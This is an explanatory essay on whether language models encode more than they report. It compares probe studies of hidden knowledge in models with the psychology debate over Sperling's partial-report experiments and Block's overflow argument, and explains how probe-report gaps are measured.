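# Do language models represent more than they can report, and how would we know?

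## What the question asks, and the parts of a language model it concerns

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. It computes each prediction from long lists of numbers that its users never see, and those numbers sometimes indicate a better answer than the one the model gives. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, thirty times which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once, but a simple classifier that read the model's internal numbers selected Blaenavon.

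To judge whether the model knew the answer but failed to give it, we need to know what happens between a question and a reply, and what a classifier's success is evidence of.

### From question to answer

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each token's position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers that it passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a model of this size. This list is the residual stream, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the start of the stack, it encodes little more than which token is at that position. Later layers add what they compute from this list and from those at earlier positions, so the word "Wales" can affect the numbers at the question mark. From here on,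 "internal state" means the list of numbers (the activations) at one layer and one position.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state $h_L$ by a fixed matrix $W_U$, the unembedding matrix. The product $W_U h_L$ contains one score (logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The program then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It appends the token to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

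Thirty runs of the Welsh question could give two different answers because the answers were sampled. The state at the end of the question was the same every time, and only the random draws differed. For a yes-or-no question, the choice between the two words depends on a single number, the margin, which is the output score of YES minus that of NO. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) track the margin in a model that answers YES to everything.

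### Reading a state with a probe

The classifier in the Welsh case was a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off a language model's internal states. Orgad and colleagues had the language model answer many questions, marked each answer right or wrong, and recorded the internal state at a chosen layer and position. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the marks from the states. It multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. Training the probe does not change the language model. For a new question, the researchers sampled thirty answers and chose the one with the highest probe score. Probing requires access to a model's internal states, so this research relies heavily on models whose weights anyone can download.

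Probes are usually scored by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random positive case (here, a correct answer) a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The score can depend heavily on which token the probe reads. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Orgad and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.71 for Mistral-7B-Instruct when the probe read the last token of the reply. The AUC rose to 0.85 when the probe read the token that completes the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. A probe's failure at one position is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the information at any position.

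AUC also measures only ranking. A set of scores can put every correct answer above every wrong one and still lie entirely on one side of the cut-off that turns scores into verdicts. Some apparent gaps between a model's internal states and its answers come from comparing a probe's AUC with the model's plain accuracy, which is a different measure.

### What counts as a report

A report here is anything in a model's output that bears on the content in question. The simplest kind is an answer, but a report can also be a statement of the model's confidence in an answer or a description of its own state, such as "I hesitated between two towns."

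A model's answers, its verdicts on proposed answers and a probe on its internal states can disagree, as an example in *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers asked Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine of the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" a probability near zero. It never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, although the shorter "Volvo", which also counts as correct, did appear. When the researchers proposed answers and asked whether each was correct, the model gave the word "True" a probability of 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". A probe on the model's internal states ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

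The probability of "True" belongs to the output scores, though a user who reads only the text never sees it. Gekhman and colleagues also asked the model to write its confidence as a number, on several scales, but this worked so poorly in their setting that they dropped it. Anyone who claims that a model "cannot report" something ought to specify which of these channels the investigator tried.

The kinds of report also differ in how one checks them. An investigator can check an answer against facts about the world. Checking a stated confidence of 80 per cent requires many answers given with that confidence, about four in five of which should be correct. Checking a description of an internal state requires a measure of that state that does not rely on the model's reports.

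### Three senses of "represents"

"The model represents the right answer" can mean several things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways in which neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists use the word "represent". In the loosest sense, an internal state represents whatever it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter sense requires information that bears on the system's goals, in a format that a later process could use. The standard test for such a format is whether a linear decoder can read it. The strictest sense requires that the system actually use the information, which is a causal claim. Baker and colleagues state that decoding cannot establish this claim. A rat's brain might carry decodable information about the texture of a maze's walls even though the rat doesn't use it to find its way.

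Work on language models makes much the same distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 criteria, which require a pattern of activations to carry information about a property and the system to use that information for its task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as evidence of use if the model's behaviour gets worse when the internal representation becomes less accurate.

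Neither criterion involves reports, so this question needs a third. Content is decodable if a probe can extract it, used if it affects what the model does, and reportable if the model can put it into its output when asked. Reportable content is always used, because reporting it is one way of using it. But a model can also use content that it cannot report. For example, it might track the length of a line in characters, and break the line in the right place, without being able to give the number. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that this is normal, with a small set of reportable content amid much more processing that the model cannot report. Its evidence comes from the Jacobian lens, a tool that finds the internal directions that make a model more likely to say particular words.

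The difficult case is information that a probe can decode but the model never uses. The model does not mention it, but it is odd to say the model failed to report it when the information played no part in anything the model did.

### Why counting bits settles little

If the question is only about capacity, the answer is yes, because a model's internal state can hold more information than the next token. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most $\log_2 150{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. An internal state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits.

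But these capacities are only upper limits on content. For a fixed model, the state is a function of the text so far, so it cannot take more distinct values than there are possible texts. After a 20-token prompt, the state can carry at most about 344 bits, even if its capacity is larger. A report can also run to many tokens: 20 can carry the same 344 bits, and about 3,800 would match the state's full capacity. So the bit count gives no reason to think that the state holds anything of interest, or that an ordinary reply is too short to convey it.

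In principle, all the information in the prompt survives in the state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard models of this type, different prompts almost surely produce different final states at the last token. This means the map from prompts to states is almost surely injective.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's parameters. Every component of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this distance is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues show how to construct parameters that give the two prompts different states, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Randomly chosen starting parameters therefore give the two prompts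 the same state with probability zero. Training does not change this, because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region of parameters with positive volume to one with zero volume.

They also looked for collisions in trained models. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two gave the same last-token state. The known exceptions are artificial, such as a model in which someone has given two vocabulary items exactly the same embedding (the list of numbers that stands for a token at the input). The proof doesn't cover models whose parameters have been rounded to a few bits, but the rounded models they tested had no collisions either.

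Nikolaou and colleagues then inverted the map with an algorithm that works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. It recovered every token of 100 twenty-token prompts from the states of GPT-2 Small, but it needs the states at all positions. Efficient recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they left open how to do it. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that the components of a transformer, taken as functions on arbitrary numbers, map different inputs to the same output, and that models count as invertible only over a restricted set of inputs.

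Injectivity makes the loose sense of "represents" useless here. If the state preserves the whole prompt, it preserves every typing error and the number of times the letter "e" occurs, and any one-word answer leaves out nearly all of that. In this sense every model represents more than it reports, and so does a program that stores the prompt and always prints "yes".

### Usable information

The data processing inequality, a second result from information theory, is that the output of a computation on $X$ can't carry more information about something else, $Y$, than $X$ does. A model computes its internal state from the prompt, and its weights are part of that computation. So by this measure, the state in which the probe found Blaenavon holds no more information about the correct answer than the text of the question did. Villuri and colleagues point out that the later steps, from final state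 to margin to one-word answer, can also lose information about the correct verdict but can't add any.

A measure of information that counts a question as containing its own answer is flawed, and the flaw is that it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's classical theory, these messages have high information about the enemy's plans because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code, but to anyone else they are noise until someone decrypts them.

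Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a reader. Let $V$ be the set of prediction rules that the reader can apply, and let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that rule $f$ gives to the true value $y$ after seeing $x$. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the average surprise under the best available rule:

$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

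Usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces that uncertainty, compared with seeing nothing:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Without further evidence, we have one bit of uncertainty about whether any given answer is correct. If the best linear probe on the model's internal states always assigns the truth a probability of 0.9, about 0.15 bits of uncertainty remain, so the states hold about 0.85 bits of information usable by a linear probe. Encrypting the states would reduce that amount to about zero, although no information in Shannon's sense would be lost. Computation can also create usable information, and this is a fair description of what a model's layers are for.

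Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, connect this to probes. A table that assigns a unique integer to every sentence has the same classical information about grammar as the states of a trained language model, but nobody would study grammar by looking at the integers. On their account, a probe estimates usable information, and the choice of probe is a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property.

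Results can depend heavily on the choice of decoder. A powerful enough decoder can compute information that the representation doesn't yet make explicit. Baker and colleagues note that some sufficiently complex decoder could recover an object's identity from the raw signals of the retina, long before the brain has recognised anything. A decoder that is too weak misses content in a format it cannot handle. Researchers commonly compromise by using linear probes, reasoning that if one weighted sum can extract something, the model's next layer probably can too. That rationale is decent, but the use of linear probes is still a convention.

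Even a simple probe can succeed by using information that was already easy to read from the input. To account for this, Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on a baseline, such as the identity of the words, and another on the baseline together with the model's internal state. They attribute only the second probe's improvement over the first to the internal state. With a suitable baseline, this improvement roughly measures what the model has computed rather than copied from the input.

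The question is whether a model's reports leave out task-relevant content that the model has worked out and that a simple reader can extract from its internal states. The answer could be yes or no.

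## The debate about whether people see more than they can report

Psychologists were asking whether people see more than they can report long before language models existed. People shown a card of letters for a twentieth of a second usually insist that they saw more letters than they can name, and researchers have argued for over sixty years about whether to believe them. Through this debate, researchers have learned to distinguish what a person experiences from what the person stores, can use and can say. All of these except experience have counterparts in language models.

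### The partial-report experiment

In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, the psychologist George Sperling (1960) pointed out that when people are asked "What did you see?", their answers leave out whatever they saw but forgot before they could report it. He compared his solution to a school exam. An examiner can find out how much students know without asking them to write down everything. A few questions are enough, provided the students can't tell in advance which ones will come up.

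Sperling's five subjects looked into a device that lit up a card for 50 milliseconds. The largest cards had twelve symbols, a mix of letters and numbers, in three rows of four. In the "whole report" condition, subjects wrote down everything they could and guessed the rest. On average they put 4.3 symbols in the right places. Each subject's score stayed nearly the same when Sperling used cards with fewer symbols (down to about five letters) or arranged the letters differently. He also varied the exposure from 15 to 500 milliseconds on six- and eight-letter cards. This had no systematic effect, so the limit did not come from a lack of time to look.

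In the "partial report" condition, a tone sounded as the light went off. A high tone meant that the subject should write down the top row, a middle tone the middle row and a low tone the bottom row. The tones came in random order, so nobody knew which row to report until the card had gone. Subjects got about three of the four symbols in the chosen row. As the tone could have picked any row, about three symbols must have been available from each:

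$$3 \text{ rows} \times 3.03 \text{ symbols} \approx 9.1 \text{ symbols}$$

The estimates for individual subjects ranged from 8.1 to 11.0. The average was 40.6 of the 53.6 bits on the card. A 1956 review had put the maximum a person could take in at under 25 bits per glance.

Sperling found his subjects betting on one row. On two-row cards with a delayed tone, one of them made 26 of his 30 errors in the row he wasn't favouring. But betting can't produce the surplus. Suppose a subject holds $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ symbols from the three rows when the tone sounds. If the three tones are equally common, the average score is $(a_1 + a_2 + a_3)/3$, and three times that is the total held, however the subject spreads it. Someone who held only 4.3 symbols would average about 1.4 per trial whether they watched all the rows or only the top one. The real subjects averaged about 3.

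The surplus nearly disappeared within a second. When the tone came just before the card lit up, subjects reported 82 per cent of the chosen row correctly, which implies that 9.8 symbols were available. When it came a second after the card had gone, they reported 38 per cent correctly, which implies about 4.6 symbols, close to the whole-report result. Psychologists now call this short-lived store iconic memory.

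Sperling was measuring information available for report. Subjects could have reported nearly any symbol if the tone had cued its row in time, but they could not report them all. The experiment therefore found a limit on how much people can report after one glance, rather than content that they could not report under any cue.

### Cues that come later

In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), the philosopher Ned Block describes two later experiments that make it unlikely that the surplus is little more than an afterimage in the eye. An afterimage might have explained it because the surplus lasted only a few tenths of a second.

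In the first, Landman and colleagues (2003) showed people eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then a second set of rectangles. A line pointed at one rectangle, and the subject had to say whether it had turned. To correct for guessing, the researchers used a measure called Cowan's K. Suppose that a subject holds K of N items in memory. The line then points at a remembered item with probability K/N, and the subject answers correctly. Otherwise they guess "changed" at some rate g. The rates of correct "changed" answers (H) and false ones (F) are then

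$$H = \frac{K}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)g, \qquad F = \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)g$$

and subtracting one from the other gives $K = N(H - F)$. With eight rectangles, a subject who was right on 80 per cent of the changes and wrongly reported a change on 30 per cent of the other trials would have a K of 4.

K was about 4 when the line appeared only with the second set, but between 6 and 7 when it appeared during the blank, up to 1.5 seconds after the rectangles had gone. People did just as well when either the size or the orientation might change as when only the size might, so they seem to have stored the two features together.

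Sligte and colleagues (2008) used up to 32 items and found that the benefit of a late cue could last four seconds in practised subjects. They also separated the eye's contribution from the brain's by comparing black-and-white figures, which leave a strong afterimage in dark-adapted eyes, with red figures on an equally bright grey, which leave a much weaker one. With an early cue, people held nearly 32 of the black-and-white figures but only about 17 of the red ones. With a cue late in the blank interval, they held about 16 of either kind. A flash of light just after the display removed the black-and-white advantage. The same flash a second later had no effect, but a patterned image at that point cut capacity to the level of ordinary working memory. Block's conclusion that the longer-lasting store is in the cortex is hard to dispute.

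The main parties to the debate accept that people briefly hold more detail than free report reveals, but it is less clear whether they hold it in a separate store. Phillips (2018) reports in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness* that some researchers doubt the capacity figures, and others think that a late cue protects items from interference within a single memory.

### The argument for overflow

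Block distinguishes two meanings of "conscious". Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to have an experience. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, deciding and reporting. In the 2007 article, he defines access narrowly, so that information is accessible only if it is already in the global workspace, a small shared store that feeds all of these processes.

Access in this sense does not require being able to report. A fully paralysed person may be able to think about what they see but not tell anyone. Block cites a patient who met the criteria for a vegetative state. When researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis, her premotor cortex became active just as a healthy person's would. She gave no report in the ordinary sense, but she had evidently understood the request and acted on it.

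The overflow thesis is that phenomenal consciousness holds more than the workspace does. The argument has four steps:

1. Subjects say that they see all or almost all of the items in the display, and we should believe them unless we have evidence against it.
2. Cued tests show that detailed information about almost all of the items survives after the display has gone.
3. The workspace holds only about four items.
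4. The best explanation is that people experience the specific shapes of almost all the items but can bring only about four of them into the workspace.

If that is right, experience and access have different capacities and must depend on at least partly different machinery.

A test with rhesus monkeys also supports the figure of four. Block describes how researchers put apple slices, one at a time, into two buckets in front of the monkeys. The monkeys reliably chose the fuller bucket when neither held more than four slices, but they picked at random between three slices and eight.

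The argument depends on the subjects' testimony. Without it, the experiments show a large store that fades and a small one that lasts, but they don't support any conclusion about experience. Block also acknowledges that the last step is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. He compares it to measuring the moon's diameter. Repeated measurements vary, and astronomers can study their errors only by taking more measurements. They can still separate errors from real changes in the moon by modelling both and seeing what fits. He thinks we could learn in the same way, from a good overall theory, that reports miss some of what people experience. The second half of his case is that psychology and neuroscience fit together better if the brain's basis for experience doesn't include the machinery of access.

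He also concedes that any one item is accessible if a cue picks it out in time, so the items are inaccessible only in that they can't all get into the workspace together.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache think the testimony comes from an illusion. People can bring any letter to mind by attending to it, and they mistake this for seeing all the letters at once. Someone might likewise think a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they open the door. Block replies that people describe a full display even when nobody asks them to name any letters. This isn't decisive, since they could be silently bringing letters to mind without being asked.

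His better evidence comes from Loftus and Irwin, who worked with a grid of 25 cells. They showed 12 dots, then 12 more in other cells, and asked which cell was still empty. In a separate test, people rated how much the two halves looked like one complete grid. The ratings almost perfectly tracked success at finding the empty cell. So people's descriptions of how a display looks can be accurate, even without a cue. But someone who finds the empty cell has had access to the whole grid in some form, so the result does not show that experience goes beyond access.

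### Other explanations of the surplus

One rival explanation, from Sid Kouider and colleagues, is that people see scattered fragments of the uncued letters, and expectation supplies the impression of complete ones. This has some support, since people fail to detect unexpected items in the uncued positions of displays like Sperling's (Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld, 2025, *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*). The idea works less well for colour. Phillips (2016), in *No watershed for overflow*, points out that a fragment of a blue-green letter would presumably also be blue-green, so a person who saw the fragment would see the specific colour.

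James Stazicker and others propose that the experience is generic, meaning that people see rows of letter-like forms without seeing which letters they are, much as they are aware of text at the edge of their vision. In reading experiments that Phillips cites, people failed to notice when strings of Xs replaced the words away from where they were looking. On this view, subjects who say they saw the whole array are telling the truth, but they mean less by it than Block supposes.

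In a 2011 paper, Block objected that it is hard to understand what seeing "letterness" with no specific shapes would be. Phillips answers with Block's own earlier work. In 1983, Block criticised the assumption that a picture must be definite in every visual respect, which he called the "photographic fallacy". If a picture can leave a shape or colour unspecified, it is not obvious why an experience can't. This seems a good answer to Block's objection, but it does not show that the experience in these experiments is generic.

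Another possibility is that the tone changes the experience, whereas Sperling's calculation assumes that it samples what is already there. Phillips suggests that the letters may be stored unconsciously, and that the tone determines which of them become conscious. The tone comes after the letters have gone, but there is experimental evidence that later events can affect whether people see something.

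Claire Sergent and colleagues (2013) showed people a faint striped patch, then used a cue to draw their attention to where it had been. Cues as late as 400 milliseconds after the patch vanished made people better at judging it and more likely to say they had seen it. Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, separated guesses from imprecise answers and found that late cues helped almost entirely by reducing guesses. Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues (2024), in *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception*, found that people relied more on late cues as the target became harder to see.

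In the most striking version, Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026), in *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, flashed a written word for 12 to 48 milliseconds between strings of symbols that made it very hard to see. About a fifth of a second after the word disappeared, people heard a spoken word. When the two words were related ("hedgehog" followed by "porcupine"), people were better at detecting that a written word had appeared and at naming it, but no better at saying whether it had been in capitals or lower case.

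People might have caught the letters "edg" and worked out the rest from the spoken cue. To test this, Rimsky Robert and colleagues looked at trials on which people had named the word correctly. People also got the case right on 92.9 per cent of these trials after an unrelated cue, but on only 86.3 per cent after a related one. So the related cue seems to have added trials on which people knew the word but not its appearance. If people were guessing the case on those extra trials, the extra trials would make up about 15 per cent of the correctly named trials after a related cue. The spelling of the wrong answers didn't suggest that people were completing half-read words.

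These results make it credible that a cue can bring a past stimulus into awareness, but they do not show that Sperling's tone did so, because his letters were in plain view and these stimuli were barely visible. Phillips, whose suggestion the results seem to support, does not think that Sergent's experiment settles anything. A defender of overflow can say that people consciously saw the faint patch all along and that the cue helped them remember it long enough to report it. But without a helpful cue, subjects often said they had seen nothing. The defender must discount that testimony while relying on the testimony of subjects who say they saw every letter.

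The last alternative is that people can access more than is usually assumed. Sergent and Geraint Rees argued in 2007 that conscious access goes beyond overt report, so the limit is on what people can report. Phillips describes two theories with similar implications. Peter Carruthers holds that information can be broadcast across the mind in two ways. Working memory can broadcast only a few items because it has to sustain them without input from the senses, but perception that is still receiving input can broadcast much more. Steven Gross and Jonathan Flombaum treat working memory as a flexible resource with no fixed number of slots. On either theory, people could experience a rich scene and have access to all of it, even though they can name only four letters a moment later.

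### Two attempts at a better test

Bronfman and colleagues (2014) looked for evidence that people see uncued details, without cueing those details to test for them. As Phillips describes the experiment, a cue told people which row to attend to before they saw 24 coloured letters in four rows. A second cue then told them which letter from that row to report. In some blocks they also had to judge whether the colours in the other rows had been varied or similar. They judged the colours better than chance, and their memory for the letters did not suffer.

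The visual system has to register individual colours to tell varied colours from similar ones. Bronfman and colleagues argued that people must therefore have been conscious of individual colours that never entered working memory. Phillips accepts that the visual system registers these colours but sees no reason to think that people are conscious of them. People might be conscious only of a summary, an impression of variously coloured letters, which is also all they could report. A conscious summary would explain just as well why Bronfman and colleagues found that accurate judgments of variety went along with reports of seeing the colours.

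Phillips reports that Ward and colleagues asked the subjects how well they had perceived the colours, and offered four answers, from no sense of colour to a clear sense of each letter's colour. Most people said they had perceived colour only in a general way. Those who claimed to have seen the individual colours clearly did not appear to judge colour variety any better than those with a vague impression. In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the colours in the uncued rows on half the trials while keeping the variety the same. People could still judge the variety but completely failed to notice the shuffling.

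Phillips argues that this does not refute overflow either, because both sides agree that the individual colours never reach the memory that supports reports, so both should expect people not to report them. That is correct, but the result still weakens the original argument for overflow, which started from people's claim to have seen everything. When these subjects were given more precise options, most of them did not make that claim about the colours.

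Other researchers have measured confidence, because if people are conscious of what is in iconic memory, they should know when their answers from it are right. Vandenbroucke and colleagues (2014) found that confidence tracked accuracy about equally well for briefly held items and for items in working memory. But they measured confidence after a cue had singled out the item, and Phillips objected that this provides no evidence about items without a cue.

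Comay and colleagues therefore removed the location cue. Their 101 participants saw a ring of letters for a quarter of a second and then said where a named letter had been. The question came either a quarter of a second or eight seconds later. The program added a letter to the next ring after each right answer and removed one after each wrong answer, so people were right about half the time at both delays.

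People could handle more letters at the short delay, which agrees with Sperling, but their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than at the long delay. The difference in AUC, which measures this separation, was only about 0.03 in an analysis that allowed for variation in the number of letters, and confidence was informative at both delays. Comay and colleagues acknowledge that eight seconds may simply give people longer to reflect on what they saw. The result is modest evidence against a fully rich experience.

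### The methodological puzzle

In 2012 Block bet that researchers would settle within ten years whether consciousness requires access. Phillips thinks they have made no real progress, because of a problem Block had identified. To study consciousness, researchers have to start with states they agree are conscious and states they agree are not. They choose these states based on what people say or deliberately do. But people have access to whatever they can say or act on. So the starting cases involve either both consciousness and access or neither, and it is hard to see how they could show that one can occur without the other.

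Block illustrates the problem with G.K., a patient with a brain injury. When there was something on his right, G.K. said that he could not see a face on his left. Yet the brain area that responds to faces was almost as active as when he did report seeing one. G.K. may have experienced the face without having access to the experience, or activity in that area may not be enough for an experience. His report can't settle which is true, because he would say that he saw no face in either case.

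Phillips has a two-step method that produces this kind of stalemate from almost any result. A theorist accepts whatever the experiment shows about what the brain stores and processes, then rejects the assumption that links the stored content to experience. A sceptic about overflow can treat the extra letters and colours as unconscious. Someone who believes in overflow can likewise respond to Sergent's late cues and Ward's questions by saying that people were conscious of more than they kept.

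Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by studying experience without asking for reports. In one experiment that Phillips discusses, each eye sees a different image, so the viewer's experience switches back and forth between them. Eye movements and pupil size reveal the switches, so viewers don't have to report them. The analysis subtracts the brain activity in a control condition, where the image on the screen really does change. When people stopped reporting, the differences in activity at the front of the brain, which many researchers associate with access, largely disappeared. This could mean that experience doesn't need frontal activity. It could also mean that frontal activity is part of seeing both kinds of switch, because the subtraction would then cancel it out.

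Nicholas Shea has suggested treating consciousness as a natural kind, as chemists treat water. Researchers would collect many possible signs of consciousness and see which cluster together. Two clusters might mean that experience and access are separate. Phillips replies that one cluster could just as well be unconscious processing that prepares information for access, while the other contains both experience and access.

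Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett conclude that experience without access is not a scientific hypothesis, because nobody could confirm or refute it. Phillips thinks this goes too far, because their argument at best rules out experience with no function, and an experience could affect emotion without being available for reasoning or report. He adds that if nobody can test the claim that experience occurs without access, it is unclear how anyone could test the opposite claim. He concludes that we don't know whether consciousness requires access or, for now, how to find out.

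### What carries over to language models

The most useful lesson for work on models is to compare free report with cued report. A model that leaves a date out of its summary of a long document may still be able to give the date if asked, which is why researchers also run cued tests. Sperling's multiplication works only if the questions cover all the material, are chosen at random, and are shown to the model only after the material. Guessing can also inflate a model's score more than it did in Sperling's experiment. It could have added at most about 0.4 symbols to a score on his twelve-symbol cards, but a model can get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right by chance.

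The distinction between storage and access also applies to language models. If a model leaves something out but reports it when asked, it had access to that content in the broad sense in which Sperling's subjects had access to every row. Content that a probe finds but no question brings out is more like the activity in G.K.'s face area, and it raises the same doubt about whether the system uses it.

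The worry that a cue creates what it seems to reveal applies differently to language models. Most of them process text from left to right, so a question at the end can't change the internal states at earlier positions, but it can start a new computation on them. If someone asks whether the third sentence of a passage has an even number of words, the model may begin counting only then. A right answer shows that the model could work out the answer from what it had stored. To find out whether it had worked it out before the question, an investigator can probe the earlier states, which nobody could do with Sperling's subjects.

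Other differences make models easier to study. A model can draw on its states for earlier text as long as that text stays in its input, whereas a briefly seen image fades after about a second. Sperling could ask about only one row per glance and had to average over many cards. With a model, an investigator can return to exactly the same state and ask about every row in turn, or edit the state and see whether the answer changes.

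The two sides of the human debate largely agree about what people store and what they can report, but disagree about which of it is conscious. The question about models concerns only storage, use and report, so answering it doesn't require settling whether a model experiences anything.

A version of the puzzle can return when researchers train a probe on a model's descriptions of its own state. The probe learns to predict those descriptions, so when its output differs from one of them, the difference alone can't show whether the description left something out or the probe was wrong. Orgad and colleagues avoided this problem by training their probe on whether answers were correct.

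## Measuring the gap between what a probe finds and what the model answers

When a question has a known answer, researchers can mark a model's answer and a probe's verdict against the same facts. The amount by which the probe does better is the probe-report gap. The full procedure for measuring it has five steps:

1. Choose questions whose correct answers are on record.
2. Collect candidate answers to each question, some correct and some incorrect, usually by sampling from the model.
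3. Score each candidate using the model's output probabilities.
4. Score each candidate using a probe on the model's internal states.
5. Compare how well the two sets of scores separate correct candidates from incorrect ones.

If the model's answer is a number, a grade or a confidence level, researchers can compare it directly with the probe's estimate, without using candidate answers.

### Choosing the layer, the position and the labels

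Researchers rarely know in advance which layer is best for a probe, so they usually train one at every layer and keep whichever does best on questions set aside for this choice. Choosing on the final test questions would make the probe look better than it is, because the best of thirty or so scores is partly luck. The exact layer often matters little. Gekhman and colleagues found that their probes improved over roughly the first third of the layers and then stayed almost level.

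What a probe result shows depends on the token position at which the probe reads the model's state. A probe at the end of a question reads a state that the model computed before its input contained any answer. Gekhman and colleagues instead read the state after the model had processed the question together with a proposed answer. *LUMOS* (2026) does something similar for multiple-choice questions. It appends each option to the question, reads the state at the last token, and selects the option with the highest probe score. Success at this position shows that the model's computation separates right answers from wrong ones when they are supplied, but not that the right answer was already in the state when the question ended.

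A probe also needs labeled training examples, and Gekhman and colleagues saw a risk in both usual ways of getting them. One way is to pair each question with its recorded answer and a made-up wrong one. The model may assign a low probability to made-up answers, so the probe could learn to detect improbable text instead of errors. The other way is to let the model answer and then mark its answers right or wrong. The model mostly answers correctly when it has information about the question, so the probe could learn to detect familiar questions, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

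They tried to avoid both problems by training mainly on questions that the model could answer. They used the model's own greedy answer as the correct example and sampled more randomly to get a wrong one. This is sensible, but they did not test whether the usual methods cause these problems.

### Earlier probes for truth

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It turns each question into two statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no, and records the model's internal state for each. It then looks for a direction in the states that gives the two statements probabilities adding up to about 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. A probe that gave every statement a probability of 0.5 would also pass this test, so the method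 penalises uncertainty as well.

The two statements can differ in properties other than truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent difference is the wording, which the method removes, and that the next most prominent difference is not necessarily knowledge.

*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used labelled statements instead in 2023. They trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from the internal states of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. They tested it on a topic that was not in its training data, so that it could not succeed just by learning facts about that topic.

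*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the models' own answers on three sets of questions. For GPT-J, an early open-weight model, the probe was right on 62.5 per cent of general yes-or-no questions and the model on 61.8 per cent. On science questions, the figures were 88.6 and 84.1 per cent. The gap was much larger on true and false factual claims, at 71.0 against 50.4 per cent, but the model's answers to these were no better than chance. Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably have changed the pattern of disagreements.

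They also looked at how confident the probe and the model were when they disagreed. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only on the factual claims, where the probe also made many errors. In most other disagreements, at least one of the two was uncertain. A weighted average of the two sets of probabilities beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, so the models' outputs also contained information that the probes missed. Some of the probes' advantage may come from training, since GPT2-XL's direct answers beat the probe on two of the three datasets after the researchers fine-tuned the model on similar questions.

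Orgad and colleagues (2024) went on to use probes to choose among thirty sampled answers to the same question, as in the Welsh example.

### A measure of hidden knowledge

Much of this research tested probes on one statement or answer at a time. Gekhman and colleagues objected that a probe can do well on such tests by detecting uncertainty. A model's states may indicate that an answer is doubtful without containing any information about which answer is correct. Their measure, K, therefore compares answers to the same question. It is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that a scoring method puts in the right order. If $C$ is the set of correct candidates, $W$ the set of incorrect ones and $S(a)$ the score of answer $a$, then

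$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (c, w) \text{ with } S(c) > S(w)}{|C| \times |W|}$$

K is close to an AUC computed separately for each question, except that a tie counts as a failure. Under the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its internal states gives a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities.

In an invented example, a question has two correct candidates, both spellings of an author's name, and five incorrect ones, which gives 2 × 5 = 10 pairs of a correct and an incorrect candidate. The output probabilities rank one spelling above four of the wrong names and the other above two, so they order six of the ten pairs correctly and K is 0.6. The probe ranks one spelling above all five wrong names and the other above four, so it orders nine pairs correctly and K is 0.9. The difference is 0.3, and the relative gap is 0.3 /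 0.6 = 50 per cent.

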